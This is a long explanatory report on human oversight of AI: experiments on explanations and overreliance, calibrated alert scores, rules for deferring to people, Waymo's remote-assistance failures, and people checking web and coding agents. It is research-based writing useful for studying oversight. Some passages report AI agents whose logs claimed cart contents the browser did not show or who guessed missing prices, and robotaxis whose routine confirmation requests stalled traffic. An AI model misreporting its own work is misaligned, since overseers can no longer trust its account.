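*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its incorrect answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a drawback because it took a follow-up question to expose the invented web address.

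### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Researchers usually test explanations by giving people a series of cases with AI advice, some of it wrong. People show overreliance when they accept wrong advice, and underreliance when they reject correct advice. A good explanation should make them accept more of the correct advice without accepting more of the wrong advice. Researchers can't tell whether an explanation does this just by counting how often people agree with the AI.

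Many early experiments found that people did better with explained advice than with no advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better than the people. In a study of predicting the risk of hypoxaemia, or dangerously low blood oxygen, people alone scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.78 with an explained prediction, but the AI alone scored 0.81. People could have improved that much just by agreeing with the AI more often.

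For their main experiment, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The participants judged beer and book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). On every task, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence in its answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

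Reviews of many experiments are similarly discouraging. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often bring no improvement over the prediction alone. A broader 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but it did better where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

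Explanations are only one way to reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that make people weigh the evidence for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One made people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report that the forcing functions reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a satisfaction survey could lead a company to choose a less effective design.

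People seem less likely to follow bad advice from an AI when they already have a firm view. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful language model persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. The figure fell to 21% when they were already very confident and received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful. Operators are likely to be least sure about unfamiliar alerts, for which a detector or language model may also have little data to draw on.

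### Making errors cheaper to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

A simple version of this reasoning says that checking is worthwhile when

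*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the loss the check would prevent and *c* its cost. Suppose a tool that closes alerts is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 90% of its errors, and each uncaught error costs 200 minutes of work. A check is then worth up to nine minutes. An analyst who needs 15 minutes to search the logs by hand has a reason to skip it. With direct links to the right records, the check might take two minutes and be well worth doing.

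The same formula shows how a persuasive explanation can do harm. If the explanation convinces the analyst that the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, a check seems worth less than two minutes, so even the quick check no longer seems worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, but in harder ones, where an explanation saved more work, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they had one. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money. Mazes suit explanation unusually well, because a person can follow a highlighted path and see at once if it runs through a wall.

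Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Of the 29 results they list from earlier experiments, they judge that the explanations made verification possible in only five. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation gave a similar benefit. The only result on medical treatment, from a tool that recommends sepsis treatments, is among the remaining 21, where people and AI together did not do better than either alone.

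The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. Trivia questions and mazes are also easier to check than most medical or security decisions. Better evidence would come from experiments that change only how easy an answer is to verify, as the maze studies did.

### Experiments with language-model explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues tested whether explanations in fluent prose affect people's decisions. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

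Accuracy was about the same in all the groups. The neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone. Further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The results fit the verification account, since a paragraph about a student's study habits can't show whether the student passed.

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each person saw one of four kinds of help.

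| Help shown | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the people who read the AI's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%. They accepted more of its correct answers and fixed more of its mistakes, which is what an explanation should achieve. Readers can check a logical argument against the question, so this result also supports Fok and Weld. But the readers failed to fix more than half of the AI's errors, and each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, which looks like a copying mistake, so the difference in accuracy is more reliable than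 the difference in corrected errors.

The expert explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were much less effective, even though they dealt with the same kind of question. So even when a task is checkable in principle, the explanation has to make the check easy.

In a study of visual puzzles, by contrast, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 participants answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without changing confidence. After the explanation, confidence rose but accuracy stayed level, at 48.8%. In a second puzzle experiment with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities. With 20 people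 in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

Together, these experiments support a narrower version of the claim, that an explanation helps people catch errors only if it makes the errors easier to find. Other explanations can still be useful, for example by saving time or persuading people to accept good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example of such persuasion, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. With a richer display of the AI's advice, people accepted 77.4% of its correct advice, up from 67.8%. They rejected 35.4% of its wrong advice, down from 43.8%, though the researchers could not detect a reliable change in that figure.

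If everyone who rejected wrong advice then chose the right answer, these rates mean that accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%. It rose because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. At the same rates, the richer display would reduce accuracy if the AI were right less than about 47% of the time. A detector with a precision of 9% is far below that threshold, since it is wrong about most of the alerts it raises. A tool that recommends closing alerts, by contrast, may be right 99% of the time, so a persuasive explanation would raise overall accuracy while letting more real attacks through.

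Security staff are aware of this danger. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations who had used language models. Their main worry used to be false alarms, but as they hand over more work to the models, they worry more about attacks that people miss by relying on the output. Most valued the models for writing reports and summarising information about threats, but rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. The interviews don't measure how often people miss attacks this way.

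There is less evidence that explanations improve security decisions than that people like them. Ndichu and colleagues describe LogPrompt, a system that explains unusual entries in computer logs. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and readability, but LogPrompt's F1 score for finding the unusual entries itself was no higher than 0.45. Ndichu and colleagues also describe a trial in which 149 novice analysts worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with Microsoft's Security Copilot. Microsoft ran the trial itself, and participants knew whether they had the tool.

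### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is a much shorter form of help, but it is useful only if it is calibrated. For example, about 80% of the alerts that a calibrated detector scores at 80% are real. Many detectors aren't calibrated, so engineers adjust their scores using past alerts whose outcomes they know. A score of 0.87 might become 12% if only 12% of past alerts with that score were real.

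Calibration can also become outdated. When real problems become rarer, a detector's precision falls, and a display that still shows the old percentage will overstate the chance that an alert is real. Even a perfectly calibrated detector may not help the operator choose between alerts, for example if it gives every alert a 9% chance of being real.

Experiments disagree about how much confidence scores help. Bansal and colleagues found that they helped as much as explanations. In Cohen and colleagues' studies, people who saw probabilities had the highest average accuracy on the visual puzzles, though not by a significant margin, and the lowest on the logic questions. Wording also matters. Research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that people rely less on a language model that expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". This reduces overreliance only if the model expresses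 uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong.

An operator also has to know what to do with the number. If missing an attack costs *M* and investigating a false alarm costs *F*, escalating an alert is worthwhile when the chance *p* that it is real satisfies *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which gives

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. Keller's alert, at 12%, is above that threshold. Many people would dismiss an alert that is "12% likely", so the display should show the recommended action beside the number.

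Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose such a display in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They report that it greatly reduces missed attacks, but no analyst used it. They ran two detection models on a public set of network records and used a fixed threshold to represent the analyst's response to each display. Their calculation also used a ten-to-one cost ratio.

| Simulated display | Escalates above | Missed attacks, model 1 / model 2 | False alarms, model 1 / model 2 |
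|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence with recommendation | 9% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

The simulation assumes that analysts who see uncalibrated scores will escalate only above 70%, and that those who see the proposed display will always follow its recommendation. A test with people would need to check both assumptions. Without them, the results show only the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The second model's total cost was slightly lower with the uncalibrated display than with the label alone, although the paper presents that display as harmful.

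The proposed display also labels each alert's uncertainty, and a safety rule escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold. This rule had no effect in the simulation because it applied to alerts between 45% and 55%, which were already above the 9% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe an experiment that could test the display on 40 students and security practitioners, but they leave it for future work.

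Confidence scores can also determine which cases reach a person. Using data from their second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its most likely option was much more probable than the next one, and used the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have been 69.5% accurate, compared with 60.5% when people who saw the probabilities decided every case. Because the researchers calculated this after the experiment, the rule still needs testing on new people and new puzzles.

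## When should a system stop and ask a person?

The rule that Cohen and colleagues tested on visual puzzles accounted for the AI's uncertainty, but not for how good the person was at that kind of puzzle or the consequences of waiting. Volunteers in an experiment are already there to answer, whereas a warehouse robot or a driverless car has to interrupt someone and often stands still until that person replies.

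A system should ask when the person would, on average, prevent more loss than the asking costs:

(*s* − *h*) × *L* > *c*,

where *s* is the chance that the system is wrong if it decides alone, *h* the chance that the person is wrong about the same case, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay.

Suppose robot 17's camera shows a dented carton, which the robot must either deliver or scrap. The software gets such choices wrong 10% of the time, and an operator looking at the picture gets them wrong 2% of the time. A mistake costs $200 on average, so asking the operator reduces the expected loss by $16. The operator's time costs $1, and each minute the robot stands still costs $2, so the break-even wait is seven and a half minutes. If the operator replies after one minute, asking costs only $3. If the reply takes ten minutes, asking costs $21, and the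 robot would do better to decide alone.

The operator's error rate, *h*, is easy to get wrong. It should be measured on the cases the robot refers, which are usually harder than average, and with only the information the robot sends. If a smeared lens raises *h* to 9%, asking prevents only $2 of loss, which doesn't justify even a one-minute wait. If the operator makes more errors than the software, asking does harm even when it costs nothing.

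The system often has a third option, a safe default. Suppose the robot can leave the carton in a holding area until the evening, at a cost of $5. Deciding alone costs $20 on average, and asking costs $7 (the $3 plus the operator's own mistakes). So the robot should use the holding area without asking anyone.

### What triggers a question

A system can rarely estimate all four quantities in the moment, so designers use simpler conditions for asking, called triggers. Each trigger assumes something different about the person who answers.

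| Trigger | The robot asks when | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | its confidence in the best choice is below 80% | The person does better on cases that the software finds hard |
| Irreversibility | it is about to send goods to the crusher | The person will notice a mistake before approving it |
| Novelty | its camera shows something unlike its training pictures | The person has met such a thing before or can work out what it is |
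| Policy | it needs to enter an aisle where people are working | The person has the authority to decide and still reads each request |

A system that asks for help only when it is uncertain will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. This approach also fails when the person is unsure for the same reason as the software, as when fog on a camera lens obscures the picture for both. Asking before an irreversible action makes sense even for a reliable system because the possible loss is so large. If software makes a $100,000 mistake once in a thousand times, a person who catches every one saves an average of $100 per question.

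Novelty triggers tend to go off for harmless changes. The security system REFINE, for example, sent many more alerts to analysts after employees started using unfamiliar programs. Policy triggers are the easiest to explain and audit, but a rule can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. Policy triggers also produce long runs of routine requests, and people overlook the rare bad one. AI agents that ask for approval of each command cause the same problem.

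### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, engineers train a model to predict when a person will do better than the model. They need records of past cases that include the system's input, a person's decision and the correct answer. A common design adds "ask a person" to the list of answers the model can give. During training, the model gets a penalty of 1 if it answers alone and is wrong. If it asks, it gets a smaller penalty *k* for the interruption, plus 1 if the person was wrong.

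The average penalty is therefore *s* for answering alone and *h* + *k* for asking. The model does best by asking exactly when *s* − *h* > *k*, which is the basic rule with *k* = *c*/*L*. An ordinary confidence threshold uses only *s*. The table compares the two methods on two kinds of case, with *k* set at 5%. Under the threshold method, the system asks when its own error rate is above 25%.

| Case | Software wrong | Person wrong | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
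|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in dim light | 30% | 35% | Asks | Decides alone |
| Worker signalling by hand | 20% | 3% | Decides alone | Asks |

In 100 cases of each kind, the threshold leads to about 55 mistakes, and learning to defer leads to about 33. Both methods send people the same number of cases, but the threshold sends them the ones they are bad at.

The method assumes that future staff will perform like the staff in the records. A model trained on the answers of rested people who handled ten requests an hour will overrate tired people who handle sixty. The system also stops collecting evidence about how well people judge the cases it decides without them. If the warehouse installs better cameras and operators become good at judging obstacles in dim light, the model won't reflect the improvement, because those cases no longer go to operators. Sending a few randomly chosen cases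 to people would reveal the change.

The records also need correct answers that come from someone other than the people whose decisions are recorded. If a company marks its staff correct whenever they agree with one another, the model will learn to defer to them even when they all make the same mistake. Deferral also leaves people with only the hard cases, so over time they lose the practice that made their judgment useful, like the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms.

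### When every machine asks at once

A trigger that works for one machine can fail for a fleet, because requests from many machines queue for the same staff. Suppose 50 staff spend two minutes on each request, so they clear 25 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 35 a minute and reaches 350 after ten minutes. A request sent at that point waits 14 minutes (350 ÷ 25) before anyone looks at it. If arrivals then drop to ten a minute, the staff need about 23 more minutes to clear the backlog.

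Waits in such a queue stay short until the staff are close to capacity, then rise sharply. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the same 50 people would keep the average wait to about a second at 20 requests a minute. At 24 a minute, the average wait would be about 40 seconds, and at 26 the queue would keep growing for as long as the rush lasted. A month of one-second waits is therefore weak evidence that a company can handle a rush.

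Handling 60 requests a minute would take at least 120 staff, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. A cheaper precaution is to give every request a time limit and a safe default for when the limit passes. Aurora, one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey, requires that a missing reply not affect the safety of its driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A truck that gets no reply would, for example, pull off the freeway. Answers need time limits too. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its system blocks expired commands.

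Many requests may also have the same cause, such as a burst pipe that stops sixty robots. Software can group these requests, much as it groups alerts, and apply one person's reply to all of them. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake then affects every request in the group. If people are wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 separate replies will contain about ten mistakes, while a single reply applied to all 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of being wrong for every one. It is worth having a second person check a shared reply, and limiting it to one area and a short period.

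A company can also reduce the number of machines that might ask for help. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, calls in more people or moves requests to another centre.

### How Waymo's cars ask for help

In February 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants don't drive the cars, and they don't watch them between requests.

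When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and software assigns the request to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant may check whether the cabin is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle, and then returns to the general pool. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the average time from request to reply as "a matter of seconds". The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers. As an extra precaution, Waymo also has its cars send requests in some situations where they could confidently proceed.

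Because nobody watches continuously, an error can go unnoticed if the system doesn't request help. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered an active construction closure. It is unclear whether those cars requested help, but a closed lane that the software classifies as open would not trigger a request.

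### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for replies that they added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo later told city supervisors that the cars had handled the outage at first and that the requests mounted by evening.

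*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes by Waymo cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the same car may have stopped several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

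The surge also slowed replies on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo. The crews could see which cars were doing the most harm but had trouble reaching anyone who could move them.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and was now adapting them to its current scale. The basic rule shows why a check that suited a small fleet became harmful. The cars already had a sound procedure for dark signals, so a person's reply could prevent only a small loss. Asking was still worthwhile when the reply took seconds and few cars were waiting, but not when it took minutes and the car was standing in an intersection.

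Waymo hasn't published enough figures to reconstruct the queue, so this example is only illustrative. If each reply took 20 seconds, 70 assistants could give 210 replies a minute, enough for every car in a fleet of 3,000 to ask four times an hour. But 400 cars that each asked about a dark traffic signal every two minutes would use almost all of that capacity.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The company suspended service that evening.

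In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also speculated that robotaxi companies may sort and assign requests for help badly, so that delays grow faster than the shortage of staff alone would explain. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival could mean helping a car that has nowhere to go while the car in front of it waits. Waymo has since told the city that it has created a way to prioritise operational problems.

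Smith also questions whether pausing in a traffic lane counts as a safe default. The standard scale of driving automation classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, meaning that they can reach a safe stop without a person taking over. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

Waymo's main remedy is to inform the whole fleet about a regional outage. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city that the company can now do this, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Preventing the questions is better than answering them faster when one fact settles them all. But someone has to recognise the shared cause early, and the remedy won't help in a different emergency that nobody has prepared an answer for. SFist's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During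 Emergencies* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stood motionless again on 4 July 2026. That happened in heavy gridlock, so it doesn't show that the remedy failed.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car got a quick but wrong reply. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way and stopped, as Texas law requires. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.

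The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The car was right to stand still here, although standing still had blocked streets in San Francisco. It was already doing so when the human reply led it to act illegally.

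The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have seen a picture taken between flashes of the bus's lights, but the NTSB has not said what was on the screen. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo was working with the school district to test the lighting patterns of buses. Despite its title, the article describes an investigation that had yet to determine the probable cause. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and the NTSB had not announced a probable cause by then.

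Earlier incidents in Austin had a different cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off too soon because the software had concluded that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. Waymo finished correcting this on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the wrong answer from Michigan.

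The software fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Nobody has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant. If many did, Waymo has to improve the questions sent to remote assistants or the assistants' answers, as well as how the software detects buses.

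### Do cars reject unsafe advice?

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All assured him that a car would ignore dangerous advice from its remote staff. Zoox wrote that even if an assistant's picture is out of date, the car will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

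*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the resulting report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance. It asks why the car followed bad advice, whether the assistant had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, which is unlikely to explain a wrong answer about a bus whose stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

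The companies' assurance and Markey's doubt may concern different kinds of advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. It has much weaker grounds to reject an answer to its own question, because the question concerns something its sensors left in doubt. The Austin car could still have braked for a child in the road, but the answer "No" removed its reason for staying stopped, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it had another.

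The industry firmly separates advice from control. Waymo's assistants don't steer or brake, which limits the harm that a bad connection or an intruder could cause. But an assistant has some command authority when their one-word answer sends a stationary car past a school bus.

### Remote driving and the missing figures

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its remote staff drive cars on the road. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped car from the outer lane of a fast road to the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

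Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew, which would have helped in San Francisco during the blackout. But remote driving depends far more on a fast connection than answering a question from a stopped car, where the seconds a person spends reading and deciding matter more. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car going 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in that time, so an operator with that much total delay would brake more than a metre late. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its own delays are.

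None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them alone. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Because these figures are shares of the total, they don't show whether its cars now request help more or less often.

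Waymo is right that a count of requests is a poor measure of driving skill, because a cautious car may ask about things it could handle. But outsiders need to know how often requests arrive and how long they take to handle at the busiest moments to tell whether a fleet's staff could cope with another blackout. They also need to know how many answers were wrong to calculate how often a person's answer makes a decision worse. Waymo had also declined to tell California regulators how many cars stalled in the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Two months later, however, city officials were citing Waymo's data on stops.

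Regulators may require more. Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation that would include reporting requirements, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA began collecting public comments for new guidance on several topics, including remote assistance.

### Wording the question

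The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant that it was some other vehicle or that its lights were off. A better question would be "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?", with "Can't tell" as a possible answer. The screen should also state what each answer will do, for example "If you answer No, the car will pass the bus." Otherwise, an assistant who handles one short request after another may treat the question as a picture-labelling task.

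The assistant also needs the right context. A few seconds of video would show flashing lights that a single picture could miss. The screen could also show the software's reading, such as "stop arm detected, 90% confident", but the assistant might simply agree with it. The system could instead ask for the assistant's answer first and show the software's reading only if the two disagree.

A car should treat the assistant's answer as evidence and combine it with what its sensors detected. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. They correctly answer "No" in 98 of the other 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is therefore still 18 in 116, or about 16%. Driving past the bus at those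 odds would be reckless when waiting takes perhaps a minute.

If two assistants made their mistakes independently and both answered "No", the chance that the signals were active would fall to about 0.4%. But two people who look at the same picture, taken between flashes, are likely to make the same mistake, so the second assistant should see a later picture or live video.

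## How do people supervise AI agents that work for hours?

The remote assistant in Michigan had to answer one question about one scene, but someone who returns to an AI agent after an afternoon has to judge a long series of steps and a result that may have no single right answer. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) cite a 25-hour run by the coding agent Codex, projects that Anthropic's Claude Code worked on for several days, and teams of agents that divided up large programming jobs. If ten agents each take an action every ten seconds for eight hours, they produce 28,800 actions, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need 40 hours to read them.

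It is easy to check whether a robot delivered a shelf, but a request like "find us a good hotel" has no pass-or-fail test, and people may change their minds once they see the options. An agent also writes much of the record of its own work, so a model that misreads a web page also writes the summary of what the page contained. Robot 17's obstacle sensor, by contrast, works independently of the software that plans its route.

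### Checking a finished answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows the agent's plan, a log of every action, screenshots and a final summary. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

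In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time, but errors remained in one of the nine completed pizza orders, five of the ten appetizer lists, and ten of the twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart while the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

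Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. In the second study, people used these displays to judge whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | What it shows | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
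| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still misread a price, and a summary of the steps doesn't show that kind of error.

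For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log. Each requirement had a mark showing whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or found too little information. Clicking it brought up the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

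| Result | Ordinary log | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers people caught, so the counts in the table are inferred from its averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist only because people using the ordinary log rejected two right answers. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the checklist, but with so few cases this could be chance.

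The checklist's effect on confidence is more worrying. People using the ordinary log were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have sent the doubtful approvals to a second person. People using the checklist were about equally sure in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers. This result also rests on few cases, but it has a plausible cause. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. The ticks would be more reliable if they came from a separate check of the web page.

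Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. A log of actions isn't enough to check completeness, because it doesn't include the pages the agent never opened.

### What developers do before, during and after a run

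Checking the result is only part of supervising an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers set limits in advance by writing instruction files and listing things the agent must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others used the default settings. They then planned with the agent, agreeing on a design, splitting the job into small pieces and sometimes writing the most important lines of code themselves. One developer had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later.

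The developers rarely monitored their agents live. Most saw little reason to, because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they did look, they relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing the work afterwards. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and each correction meant another review because the agent might have changed something else. They coped with four shortcuts:

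- **Checking the plan.** They assumed that the agent had followed it, and read the plan instead of the code.
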